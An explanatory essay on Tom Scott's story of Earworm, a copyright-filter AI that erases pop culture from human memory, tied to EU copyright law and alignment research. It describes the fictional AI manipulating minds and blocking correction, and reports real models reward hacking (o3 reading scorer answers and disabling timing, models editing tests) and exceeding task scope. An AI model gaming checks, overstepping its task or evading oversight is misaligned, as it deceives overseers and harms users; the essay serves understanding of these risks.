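# Tom Scott's "Earworm": the story of a copyright AI that erases culture from human memory

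## What Tom Scott published and what happens in the story

Earworm is a fictional artificial intelligence in "The Artificial Intelligence That Deleted A Century", a short video that the British presenter Tom Scott published on YouTube on 6 December 2018. In the story, engineers at a streaming company tell Earworm to remove copyrighted works from "our system" with as little disruption as possible. Earworm takes "our system" to mean the whole world except itself, including human brains, and within days humanity has forgotten more than a century of pop culture. Some people now use the story to introduce the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend.

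Scott makes factual videos about language, science, geography and computing. He published at least one a week for ten years until he took a break in January 2024, and since March 2026 he has been posting a weekly series about the historic counties of England. He asks people who write about him to call him a "presenter" or "broadcaster", never a "YouTuber".

The Earworm video imitates the style of that factual work. TheTVDB's entry *The Artificial Intelligence That Deleted A Century* (2023) lists it as six minutes long. Scott wrote it and narrates it over animation by Jordan Husmann, as if explaining recent history to people who lived through it. The video's description continues the pretence, stating that viewers have "probably never thought about it, and never found it strange". The video belongs to a series whose title is just a fast-forward symbol. TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, describes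 the series as videos from several possible futures, so Scott isn't offering a forecast, despite his confident tone.

### The plot

Two written accounts describe the plot in some detail: TwinMind's machine-made summary, *The Artificial Intelligence That Deleted A Century*, and the TV Tropes fan page *YMMV / Tom Scott*. They agree on the main events, but each includes details the other lacks.

The story starts at Watch Now, a live-streaming app whose engineers want to keep copyrighted material off the service. In this future, the EU keeps a master database of copyrighted audio, video and text that they can work from. A program that only compared streams with the database would have been enough, but the engineers build Earworm on an experimental framework for general AI, meaning AI that can take on any task. They give it far more processing power than it needs because venture capital is paying.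 The team has little experience, no safety protocols and no ethicists. On the Friday evening before the Christmas break of 2028, they start Earworm and leave it running unsupervised.

After a day the AI is smarter than a human being. Four hours later it is ten times smarter than that, and ten minutes after that it is a superintelligence, far beyond any person. From then on, humans can't understand its log files, which engineers would normally read to find out what a program had been doing. Writers on AI risk call this an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability driven by AI improving itself. The last Friday before Christmas in 2028 is 22 December, so on the story's timetable the climb is over by late Saturday night.

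The AI takes longer to act on the world. On 27 December a microfabrication plant in Arizona releases the first mites, self-replicating machines so small that billions would fit inside one pixel of a screen. They spread, link up into an invisible network and start removing everything in the database. They overwrite computer files with zeros, blank optical discs and destabilise magnetic storage. They rearrange the ink in books and sheet music into random noise, and then erase the same material from human memory.

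Earworm's first attempts kill or cause brain damage in a small number of people near the factory. Earworm has two reasons to keep people alive, neither of which is concern for them. It learns that death counts as disruption, which it is instructed to keep low, and people know the passwords and encryption methods that protect some of the copies it is looking for.

Over a few days, people forget the songs of the Beatles, the writings of J. K. Rowling and the films of George Lucas. They still know that these artists were famous but can't recall any of their work. Whether or not Scott intended it, this fits copyright law, which protects a song but not the fact that somebody wrote it.

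Earworm then prevents anyone from undoing the deletion. It targets technically minded people who might develop a defence, adjusts the thoughts of anyone in distress, and steers AI researchers towards other projects so that they don't build a second AI. Trillions of mites remain in human brains, and Earworm is turning the asteroid belt into probes that will carry the deletion to the rest of the universe. The public knows all this and treats it as a curiosity. Nobody is even angry that a superintelligence might have built a paradise on Earth instead. According to TV Tropes, Earworm made the video itself, and could do so safely because it has already ensured that no viewer will act on what they hear. TwinMind's summary leaves out this twist.

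Earworm is built by engineers at a streaming company, not by a record label. They don't own the works and don't particularly want them gone; they want their app to stay within the rules. Although an earworm is a tune that sticks in your head, Earworm removes books and films as well as music, because it works through a database of text, video and audio.

### Copyright filters and Article 13

Much of this was topical in December 2018, when ordinary software was already doing, at enormous scale, the task that Watch Now sets its AI. YouTube's automated copyright system, Content ID, scanned each upload against files that copyright owners had supplied. An owner whose work turned up in somebody else's video could then earn money from that video, as Engadget's *YouTube paid $3 billion to copyright owners through Content ID* (2018) explains. The $3 billion was the total that YouTube had paid out by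 that November. Google (2018), YouTube's owner, also gave live streams their own section in that year's anti-piracy report, *How Google Fights Piracy*.

Engadget noted that some people had abused Content ID to claim revenue from other people's videos. A system that compares files can recognise a clip, but that doesn't establish whether the uploader had a right to use it, for example in a review or a parody.

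Meanwhile, the EU was debating a law that seemed likely to spread such filters. On 12 September 2018, the European Parliament approved its version of a new copyright directive by 438 votes to 226. (A directive is an EU law that each member state implements through its own laws.) Article 13 of the draft made platforms liable for unlicensed works their users uploaded, and critics expected that in practice every large platform would have to screen uploads automatically.

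YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, led the public campaign against it. In October she warned that the article "threatens to shut down the ability of millions of people" to post on platforms like YouTube, and called for video makers to protest under the hashtag #SaveYourInternet, Euronews (2018) reported. On 21 November five music organisations accused YouTube of "fact-free fear-mongering" and of trying to derail the legislative process, according to CREATe's *Further criticism of YouTube "scaremongering and misinformation"* (2018).

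Felix Reda, a member of the European Parliament, opposed the filters themselves, a third position and the one closest to Scott's story. In TorrentFreak's *Article 13*, Reda pointed to legal videos that Content ID had blocked or deleted, and warned that more filtering could stifle parody and quotation. Reda also told video makers not to adopt YouTube's position, saying that Wojcicki had been in Strasbourg lobbying for upload filters and cared only about avoiding legal liability.

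Reddit joined in on 28 November, urging its users to contact their representatives, and the head of Twitch, a live-streaming service, did the same on 4 December. CREATe's *Internet platforms speak out against Copyright Directive* (2018) reported both warnings on 6 December, the day Scott's video came out. The shared date doesn't show that Scott had Article 13 in mind, and the video's description doesn't mention it. Still, the plot is probably related to it, since the story involves a streaming company and an EU master database and the video came out that week.

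Parliament approved the final text of the directive on 26 March 2019 by 348 votes to 274, and the member states' governments approved it in April. Article 13 became Article 17 when the articles were renumbered. Member states had until June 2021 to put the directive into national law.

Article 17, *Use of protected content by online content-sharing service providers*, requires a platform to get permission from rightholders for the protected works its users upload. A platform without permission is liable unless it can show that it made "best efforts" to get a licence and to keep specific works off the service once their owners had supplied the necessary information, and that it acted quickly on takedown notices. Services less than three years old with a turnover below €10 million have lighter duties, which might have applied to a young start-up in Watch Now's position.

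Watch Now left out nearly all the safeguards in that article. The article rules out any general obligation to monitor. Uploads that don't infringe must stay up, and users keep the right to quote, criticise, review and parody. Anyone who loses an upload can complain, and a human has to review the decision, whereas Earworm starts work on a Friday night when the office is empty. The article also requires platforms to remove works "from their websites", which is roughly what the engineers meant by "our system" but failed to specify.

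The dispute about filters continued despite this. Google's *EU Copyright Directive* welcomed the final text's protection for platforms that act in good faith, but predicted that vague requirements would lead services to block too much to limit their legal risk. The question is now partly open again, since *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules* (2026) announced in May a call for evidence on how the 2019 directive has worked in practice. Szczepanski (2026), in *Copyright*, interprets this as a way to avoid reopening a text that caused such a fierce political battle, while the Commission concentrates on a separate initiative that covers generative AI and the piracy of live events, among other things.

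### Scott's other stories about copyright and software

Scott had made a version of the joke six years earlier in "Welcome to Life", which Boing Boing (2012) featured on 11 May of that year. In the video, the viewer has died and wakes up as a computer simulation, where they are shown a set of terms and conditions. Anyone who rejects the terms ceases to exist, while those who accept but can't afford the better packages get an afterlife with advertisements, in which the company may alter their mind to prefer the sponsors' products. The company will also delete every copyrighted work the simulated person remembers unless they pay a licence fee for it, which the viewer can't afford.

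Gizmodo's *After the Singularity, heaven will be filled with pop-up ads* quotes Scott's summary of the film, "the Singularity, ruined by lawyers". (The singularity is the supposed moment when technology runs beyond human control or understanding, and many of its enthusiasts expect people to upload their minds to computers around then.) Boing Boing names two novels that inspired the film, Jim Munroe's *Everyone in Silico*, which features a corporate afterlife, and Rudy Rucker's *Postsingular*. Techdirt's *How Copyright Would Make The 'Singularity' Infringement If It Ever Arrived* (2012) drew a serious point from the joke, that copyright law adapts badly to new technology and a backup of a person's memory is a copy.

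Both films end with songs missing from people's memories, but for different reasons. "Welcome to Life", from 2012, is a satire on law and business in which the deletion is company policy. Lawyers wrote the terms, the software carries them out correctly, and the viewer has, in a miserable sense, agreed. "Earworm", from 2018, keeps the copyright setting, but nobody at Watch Now wants anyone to forget a Beatles song. The fault lies in a badly worded instruction and the machine that follows it.

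Unlike Earworm, which has no villain, Scott's other fiction tends to follow the earlier model, where people do the harm and software gives them the means. "Oversight" is presented as a training video for volunteers who help the British state follow up whatever an automated filter flags in the country's internet traffic. In another of the fast-forward videos, a prankster steals a backup of his flatmate's brain and torments it for an audience. In "Single Point of Failure", a talk about a fictional day when Google stops checking passwords, one person causes the failure deliberately.

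Scott has also argued for shorter copyright in a factual video, which Rendle recommends in *The world's copyright system is broken*. He proposes a maximum of fifty years, instead of the current term of the author's life plus seventy. The length of the current term explains why Earworm deletes a whole century. If Scott's fifty years were counted from release, the Beatles' records and the first *Star Wars* film, from 1977, would have been out of copyright by the end of 2027, and Earworm would have had no reason to delete them.

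### Terms for what goes wrong

AI safety researchers call behaviour like Earworm's "specification gaming", which means satisfying the literal wording or measure of a goal without achieving what the person who set it intended. People do it too. If a call centre pays staff for each call they finish, some will hang up on customers. Earworm removes the listed works from a "system" in one possible sense of the word, but its makers would not have asked for the result. The term fits slightly loosely because it usually suggests a shortcut, and Earworm does far more work than anyone wanted.

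A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with a final goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Earworm mines the asteroid belt and distracts AI researchers without being told to, because raw material helps with deleting songs and a rival AI might get in the way. The same reasons would apply if its task were something else entirely, like making paperclips. That is the standard thought experiment, and TV Tropes calls the story a new version of it.

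Watch Now's instruction to keep disruption low is a plain-English version of a side-effect penalty, a term in an AI's objective that lowers its score for changes it makes beyond its task. The instruction has an effect, because Earworm stops killing people. But it also gives Earworm a reason to make the survivors stop minding the loss of their music, since people who don't miss it cause very little disruption.

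## The case that the story teaches the alignment problem well

Bill, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended the video to newcomers because it shows, without technical terms, how a machine with a badly chosen goal could cause havoc. There is a good case for the recommendation, because Earworm's behaviour closely follows two arguments that AI researchers had published before December 2018. The first is that it is very hard to state a goal in a way that leaves the rest of the world alone. The second is that a capable AI would gather resources and resist interference whatever its goal.

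### What the instruction leaves open

Both written accounts of the plot paraphrase Watch Now's instruction, so an interpretation shouldn't depend much on its exact grammar. The instruction causes harm because it doesn't state the boundary of "our system" or how to measure "disruption", although "disruption" has to stand in for everything people value apart from the removal of copyrighted works, including their lives, privacy and memories.

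In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrated the general problem with a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. Its designers can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but they can't list everything else the robot might damage, and an objective that mentions only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the rest no value. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the designers wanted something closer to "perform task X but avoid side effects to the extent possible".

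Watch Now's engineers give almost exactly that instruction, in English. Though careless, they do better than the robot's designers, and their AI still goes wrong. One reason, according to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), is that an agent can avoid side effects only if it understands the value of everything in its environment, including things its objective never mentions. The word "disruption" in the engineers' instruction doesn't give the AI that understanding.

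Whether this counts as specification gaming, in the strict sense of following the letter of a goal but missing its point, depends on which half of the instruction you look at. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, describes an AI that was rewarded for the height of the bottom face of a red Lego block. The designers wanted it to put the red block on top of a blue one, but it flipped the red block over instead, which was a much easier way to raise the bottom face.

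Deleting songs from the whole world is, strictly speaking, a mistake about scope, so it isn't much like the Lego case. The Lego agent did exactly what its specification rewarded, but Earworm first had to interpret its specification, and it chose a reading that nobody at Watch Now would have recognised. The reading isn't even consistently literal, since it counts every bookshelf on Earth as part of "our system" but leaves out Earworm, which the company had actually built. The exemption is useful to Earworm, which presumably needs its own reference copies to recognise everyone else's, but nothing in the wording supports it.

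The DeepMind article does allow a looser usage. It treats unstated assumptions as part of the specification, such as a traffic system's designers assuming that the road network's software has no security holes. It says such assumptions are often "details that simply never occurred to the designer". In "Earworm", one of those details is that the job ends at the company's own servers. A program with a fixed search space could never have made this mistake. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes the same point about chess programs. The plot therefore depends on the engineers having chosen a general framework.

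The disruption half fits the strict definition. Krakovna and colleagues warn that an agent in the real world may be able to alter whatever its objective refers to, including preferences "stored in the head of a human". In their example, a traffic system could please its users by giving good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Earworm does the equivalent when it adjusts the thoughts of people in distress, which keeps measured disruption low without achieving what the engineers meant by low disruption.

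### A worked example

Some invented numbers help to separate the two faults. Suppose Earworm picks whichever plan has the lowest loss, where

loss = copies left + *w* × disruption

and *w* is a weight that sets how much disruption matters. Start with *w* = 1 and four possible plans. All of them clear the company's servers completely, so if only the servers count, no plan leaves any copies.

| Plan | Disruption | Copies left in the world | Loss if only the servers count | Loss if the world counts |
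|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the company's servers | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 |
| Erase all files, spare memories | 300 | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| Erase all files, kill everyone | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Erase all files and memories | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Erasing people's memories along with the files counts as less disruptive than erasing the files alone, because people who remember what they have lost will complain.

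The sensible plan wins easily with the narrow scope but comes last with the wide one, where memory erasure wins by a large margin. The only difference is which copies count, since the disruption scores are the same in both cases.

With a weaker program, Watch Now could have used the same sloppy instruction for years without trouble, and the fault would have stayed hidden. An ordinary filter that can reach only the company's servers will clean them under either reading, because it can't carry out any of the other plans. The program in the story becomes more capable in about a day. Krakovna and colleagues argue that, in real systems, a poor algorithm may never find the strange solution that a slight misspecification permits, so stating the goal correctly matters more as algorithms improve.

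When the weight *w* is 0, killing everyone and erasing everyone's memories both have a loss of zero. Any weight above zero breaks the tie in favour of leaving people alive. This supports the view on TV Tropes that humanity owes its survival to the fortunate wording about disruption.

Protecting people's memories requires a much larger weight on disruption. Cleaning the servers has a loss of 1,000 + *w* and erasing memories has a loss of 50*w*, so cleaning the servers has the lower loss only when 49*w* is greater than 1,000, or *w* is above about 20.4. Raising Earworm's weight on disruption about twentyfold seems like an easy fix.

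But Earworm can lower the score of 50 by editing the people whose reactions it measures. If editing brings the disruption from memory erasure down to 11, the weight has to exceed 100. If it comes down to 2, the weight has to exceed 1,000. Once it reaches 1, the same as cleaning the servers, no weight is high enough. And if Earworm edits people until measured disruption is zero, erasing their memories has a loss of zero at every weight, and raising the weight only increases the honest plan's loss.

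### What research on side-effect penalties adds

The formula above is a simple version of one that researchers use. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) take an agent's reward and subtract a weighted measure of how far the world has moved from some baseline. One of their opening examples is an AI that has to eliminate a computer virus without needlessly deleting files, which is similar to Watch Now's job.

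They also contrast a vase with an omelette. A robot can cross a room without breaking a vase, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a good penalty should protect the vase and allow the eggs to be broken. Whether human memories are like the vase or the eggs depends on the scope of Earworm's task. If the task ends at the company's servers, they are like the vase. If it covers the world, they are like the eggs, and a penalty that lets Earworm erase them is working as designed. A penalty can still protect the memories in that case, but only if it outweighs the reward for completing the task.

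Designers of a penalty have to choose a baseline, and each obvious choice has a drawback. Amodei and colleagues saw that an agent penalised for any departure from the starting state would resist every change, including those made by people. In a toy sushi restaurant built by Krakovna and colleagues, such an agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a hungry customer can't eat it. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment where some patterns grow by themselves, the penalty led the agent to destroy new growth to bring the world closer to how it began. An Earworm with this baseline would have treated new songs as disruption.

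The other common baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. This can lead to "offsetting", in which an agent collects its reward and then undoes the result. In one experiment, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back on the belt to break because the vase would have broken without the agent. Earworm's treatment of distressed people is also a kind of offsetting. It makes them calm again because they would have been calm if it had never run, but it keeps the songs.

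Some offsetting is desirable, though. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, repeated the example of a robot that goes out shopping and shuts the front door behind it so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase in the hall. Comparing the world only with what would have happened if the agent had skipped its latest action prevents offsetting, but it also removes the reason to shut the door. They concluded that no existing baseline allowed desirable offsetting while preventing the undesirable kind.

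The choice of what to measure also matters. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant under a penalty for the total mass of waste it releases. The AI may choose a reaction that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless waste. No penalty weight solves this, because a high one shuts the plant and a lower one risks poisoning the neighbours. "Disruption" has the same defect if it measures how much trouble people make rather than what they have lost. Amodei and colleagues wrote that "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." That is reasonable only if the AI can't decide what everyone likes.

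Relative reachability, a measure from this research, might do better. It averages how much harder the agent has made it to reach each possible state of the world. After the deletion, every future in which somebody hums a Beatles tune is harder to reach, whether or not anyone minds, so calming people down wouldn't improve the score. The measure may still have a loophole, because it counts a state as reachable if the agent itself could bring it about. Earworm exempted itself from the deletion and could perhaps restore everything from its own copies. The measure could therefore count those futures as reachable, even though Earworm will never restore anything. Krakovna and colleagues tested the idea on small grids and didn't present it as a complete solution.

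The weight is hard to set even when nobody can tamper with the score. Lindner and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein, warn that the range of useful weights can be very small. Suppose that Earworm in the worked example can also do nothing, and that the company's servers hold 30 copies on top of the 1,000 elsewhere. Doing nothing then has a loss of 1,030 at any weight, and cleaning the servers beats it only while *w* is below 30. The useful weights therefore lie between about 20.4 and 30. A cautious engineer who starts at 50 and lowers the weight in steps of 15 will see Earworm do nothing at 50 and 35, then wipe out popular music at 20.

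Researchers who work on these penalties acknowledge their limits. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tells developers not to "blindly rely on even a well-tested side effect penalty". *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) found that the methods it surveyed generally dealt with side effects that were significant but not critical to safety, and so far less serious than brain damage.

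Some later work replaces the penalty with an explicit limit on what the agent may change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of AI office assistants, counts any change outside the set that the user authorised as collateral damage, even if the assistant finishes the job. When a request is ambiguous, the authorised set is empty and the assistant should ask. (Eleven leading models went ahead without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous cases, despite instructions to ask.) Under this rule, Earworm went wrong well before the mites, when it acted on an ambiguous instruction instead of waiting until somebody came back to the office. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls this kind of result "harmful success", in which an agent completes a harmless task but causes unintended harm along the way.

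### Why a copyright filter would mine asteroids

The asteroid belt needs a separate explanation, and the standard source for it is the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued against the assumption that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

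Omohundro considers any system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Such a system has a strong reason to improve its own software, because the improvement will help at every later step. It will also remove inconsistencies in its preferences, because they waste resources: somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles forever. It will protect its goal, because changing it would make all its future versions work toward something else. A chess-playing robot will try to stay on, because it can't play chess when switched off. Finally, the robot will try to acquire space, time, matter and energy, which help with almost any goal, and a goal of playing chess gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and argues that they will be present unless designers explicitly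 counteract them.

*The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, puts the argument in more general terms. It starts with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. This answers a natural objection to the story, that something so clever would lose interest in copyright. Bostrom's second thesis is instrumental convergence, for which he avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that most people fill in tax returns without having an urge to, because not doing so would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

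Some of Earworm's acts serve its final goal directly, and others are instrumental. Erasing memories, overwriting files and scrambling sheet music are direct, because each removes copies. Becoming more intelligent is instrumental. So is building the mites, since Bostrom lists molecular nanotechnology among the things that would be useful for an extremely wide range of goals. Spreading trillions of them also makes losing any one copy matter less, an advantage that Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes. Pre-empting technically minded defenders is self-protection. Scientific American gives an everyday example, a robot with orders to fetch coffee that disables its own off switch because it can't fetch anything once it is turned off. Steering researchers away from a second AI is also instrumental.

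Keeping people alive is a mixed case because it directly serves the disruption clause and indirectly helps the hunt for passwords. The probes are also mixed because they gather resources and carry the deletion outwards. Imagining a different task is a quick way to check this sorting. If Watch Now had asked Earworm to subtitle every film ever made, the instrumental acts would still have made sense, but Earworm would have had no reason to remove "Yesterday" from anyone's memory.

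Earworm could use the whole universe to erase a finite list of works, because it can never be quite certain that it has found the last copy. Bostrom has a footnote about an AI whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to keep checking that there really are 32, and it has no reason to stop as long as checking has no downside and there is nothing better to do. The two Voyager probes carry a recording of "Johnny B. Goode", so Earworm's search wouldn't end at the edge of the solar system. Taking raw material from the asteroid belt also fits the condition that there be no downside, because nobody lives there, whereas taking things on Earth causes disruption.

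### Paperclips, stamps and the disruption clause

Bostrom's better-known example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have reason to get rid of people, even with no grudge against them, because they might switch it off and they take up matter and energy that could go into paperclips. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, tells a similar story about a machine that collects stamps. It searches through all the messages it could send over the internet and sends whichever ones lead to the most stamps. At first that means bidding in online auctions, then hijacking the world's printers, and eventually turning people into stamps, since both contain carbon, hydrogen and oxygen.

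The stamp collector story better explains how a search for the best plan becomes dangerous, because the listener can follow each step from a reasonable plan to a monstrous one. Scott's story doesn't show Earworm comparing its options, but it adds an attempt at a safeguard. Anyone who hears the original paperclip story is likely to suggest telling the AI not to hurt people, which that story doesn't address because its AI has no such instruction. In Scott's story, Watch Now did include a similar instruction, and civilisation survived.

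AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, compares misaligned AI with fables such as King Midas, in which somebody gets exactly what they asked for but fails to foresee the consequences. Midas discovers his mistake when his food turns to gold and he goes hungry. The people in Scott's story also know what happened to them, but they are fed, healthy and fairly content. Asking them whether they mind would not show whether the outcome is good, because Earworm has already dealt with anyone who did.

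## The case that real AI does not behave like Earworm

In 2018, when Scott wrote the story, the usual example of a misbehaving AI was a small program playing a game. Most AI products now run on language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Unlike Earworm, these models understand ordinary instructions, seldom grab resources, and don't become superintelligent over a weekend. These objections come from the wider debate about AI risk, not from reviews of the video, but each applies to part of its plot.

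### Would a language model misread "our system"?

If you asked a current chatbot to remove pirated songs from "our system", it would almost certainly take you to mean your company's servers. A footnote on AISafety.info says that some people think stories about wishes gone wrong are less relevant now because language models appear to understand human intent, but that this is still in dispute.

The objection is right about the plot. A language model would be unlikely to make Earworm's mistake about scope, and in the worked example the sensible plan won easily once Earworm read the instruction narrowly. But an AI can understand what somebody wants and still do something else.

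There is now good evidence that this happens. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, gave OpenAI's model o3 a range of tasks in programming and AI research, many of them scored automatically, and described the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). ("Reward hacking" is another common name for specification gaming.) One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scorer would time the program and compare its output with a known correct answer. o3's program searched the scorer's working for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the mechanism that made the timing accurate, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. On another occasion, o3 redefined "equal" so that every comparison with the right answer came out true.

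METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics task matched what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. Its answers were less accurate on other tasks, and on some it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted. On one task, METR also added instructions to the prompt, such as telling o3 not to cheat, but they made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still tried to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts. METR concedes that the scenario probably looked contrived to the model.

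How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of METR's collections of tasks, and about 30% on RE-Bench, another collection. One possible reason is that o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench. The people who took METR's tests also had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one case of similar cheating among them.

METR contrasts o3 with an older AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The older program had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, and it could exploit the scoring rule without any idea of what its designers wanted. METR attributes o3's cheating to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward, including cheating. METR's tests give the model no reward, so o3 presumably learned to cheat in training.

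In the story, the bad specification is a sentence that Watch Now's engineers type, which becomes Earworm's final goal. A language model gets most of its tendencies from training, before anyone types an instruction, so the reward used in training is the more important specification. Users never see that reward and can't fix it by wording their instructions more carefully, which may be why METR's additions to the prompt did so little.

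Later work supports this explanation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested leading models in eight environments and found that all of them exploited specifications, Grok 4 most often and the Claude models least. It also compared four pairs of open-source models and found that reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to improve how a model works through problems, raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%.

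However, a model can be capable without gaming its tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) recorded no exploits by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which completed 86.2% and 88.5% of the tasks. The highest exploit rate was 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

A clean record on one test is only limited reassurance, though. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games and found that a model's behaviour in one setting didn't predict its behaviour in another. The benchmark ImpossibleBench alters programming tasks so that a model can pass only by cheating. Leading models often pass, according to *Truthgate* (2026), for instance by editing the tests.

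All this is far less serious than erasing the Beatles from human memory. METR called the cheating it saw relatively benign because it was easy to spot and o3 openly described what it was doing.

GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026, is a closer parallel to Earworm's overreach. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the company was scrapping the release over its own researchers' concerns. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. By that description, a model that surely understood English still failed to stay within the scope of a task. Jain's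 description doesn't establish how often Astra overstepped or how much harm it could have done. OpenAI also found the problem by testing the model before release, which Watch Now never did.

### Would it seek power?

In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Omohundro's and Bostrom's case for instrumental convergence. He asked what we should expect an AI to do if we know that it is perfectly rational in pursuing what it wants but know nothing about what it wants, and so treat its desires as if they were drawn at random.

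Random desires often don't make an AI more likely to choose one option over another. For every set of desires that makes one option better, there may be an equally likely set that makes the other better. If all you know is that an AI can either take the asteroid belt apart or leave it alone, random desires don't favour taking it apart, and some possible agents would prefer to keep it intact.

Gallow did find three biases. Even with random desires, a rational agent will lean towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its current desires, and choices that give it more options later. As a hypothetical example of the third bias, say one door leads to outcome A and another leads to a room where the agent can pick B or C. If the agent's desires are random, each outcome has a one-in-three chance of being its favourite, so it will choose the second door two-thirds of the time.

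That is a kind of instrumental convergence, but a weak one. If one door in a thousand leads to a choice of two outcomes and each of the others leads to a single outcome, an agent is twice as likely to choose the first door as any other, but will still choose it only about 0.2% of the time. Gallow found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which include acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument at best weakly supports the claim that superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default.

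In "A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence", Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the claim that an agent has an instrumental reason to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it has, because by then it no longer has that one. They therefore disagree with both Gallow and Bostrom. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) argues that critiques like these don't remove the safety concern but do change what its supporters need to show by experiment.

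The best reply comes from another philosopher, Tarsney (2025), who built a formal account of power-seeking in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and concluded that the convergence thesis contains "at least an element of truth". Tarsney grants that the thesis may not predict much, because you can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, money and military allies are both forms of power, and which gives an agent more power depends on its goals.

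But the thesis predicts more about agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Absolute power is like a door that leads to every outcome, so no other door can be better for the agent, whatever it wants. There is then no need to compare different kinds of power.

Earworm is that sort of agent by late Saturday night, but current AI systems aren't. The story's account of power-seeking is therefore most convincing if you already accept its account of the intelligence explosion.

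Gallow's critique also weakens the plot less than it weakens the general thesis, because Earworm's goal isn't random. An AI whose goal is to remove every copy of a song from the universe needs to reach the rest of the universe, whether or not most other goals require that. The critique does weaken the further claim that an AI with a quite different task would also have ended up among the asteroids.

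Companies train real models to be helpful and to follow rules, so the models' goals aren't random either. Tests of actual behaviour are therefore more informative here than averages over all possible desires. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models realistic, low-stakes jobs at a computer's command line, where a model could break an instruction to do something more useful for certain goals. They ran the jobs in eight variants, varying, for example, whether anyone was monitoring the model, how clear the instructions were and whether the honest route was blocked. A program checked what each model had actually done to its environment.

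The behaviour was rare across 1,680 samples, though it appeared in most of the models. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases, and three tasks accounted for 84.9%. If all goal-directed systems tended to seek power to a similar degree, you would expect a more even spread. The concentration suggests that a model's training and the details of its task matter more than any such general tendency, at least at current levels of ability.

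*SysAdmin* (2026) found something similar in 2,800 system administration tasks. An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 51 of them, or 1.82%, and a check on the judge's accuracy confirmed 40 of those cases. The judge readily detected power-seeking when the researchers explicitly told a model to seek power, so the low number doesn't seem to be due to a poor judge.

Both results count against the idea that today's models seek power by default. They are weaker evidence about Earworm, because extra power is of little use in a short task with a clear end. The models may have shown no power-seeking only because their tasks didn't require it.

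### Could it happen in a day?

In the story, Earworm goes from launch to superintelligence in about 28 hours. For anything like that to happen, an AI would have to do AI research well without people, and each improvement would have to speed up the next.

OpenAI has measured part of this on its own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that in October 2026 its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). OpenAI still describes people as central to the work.

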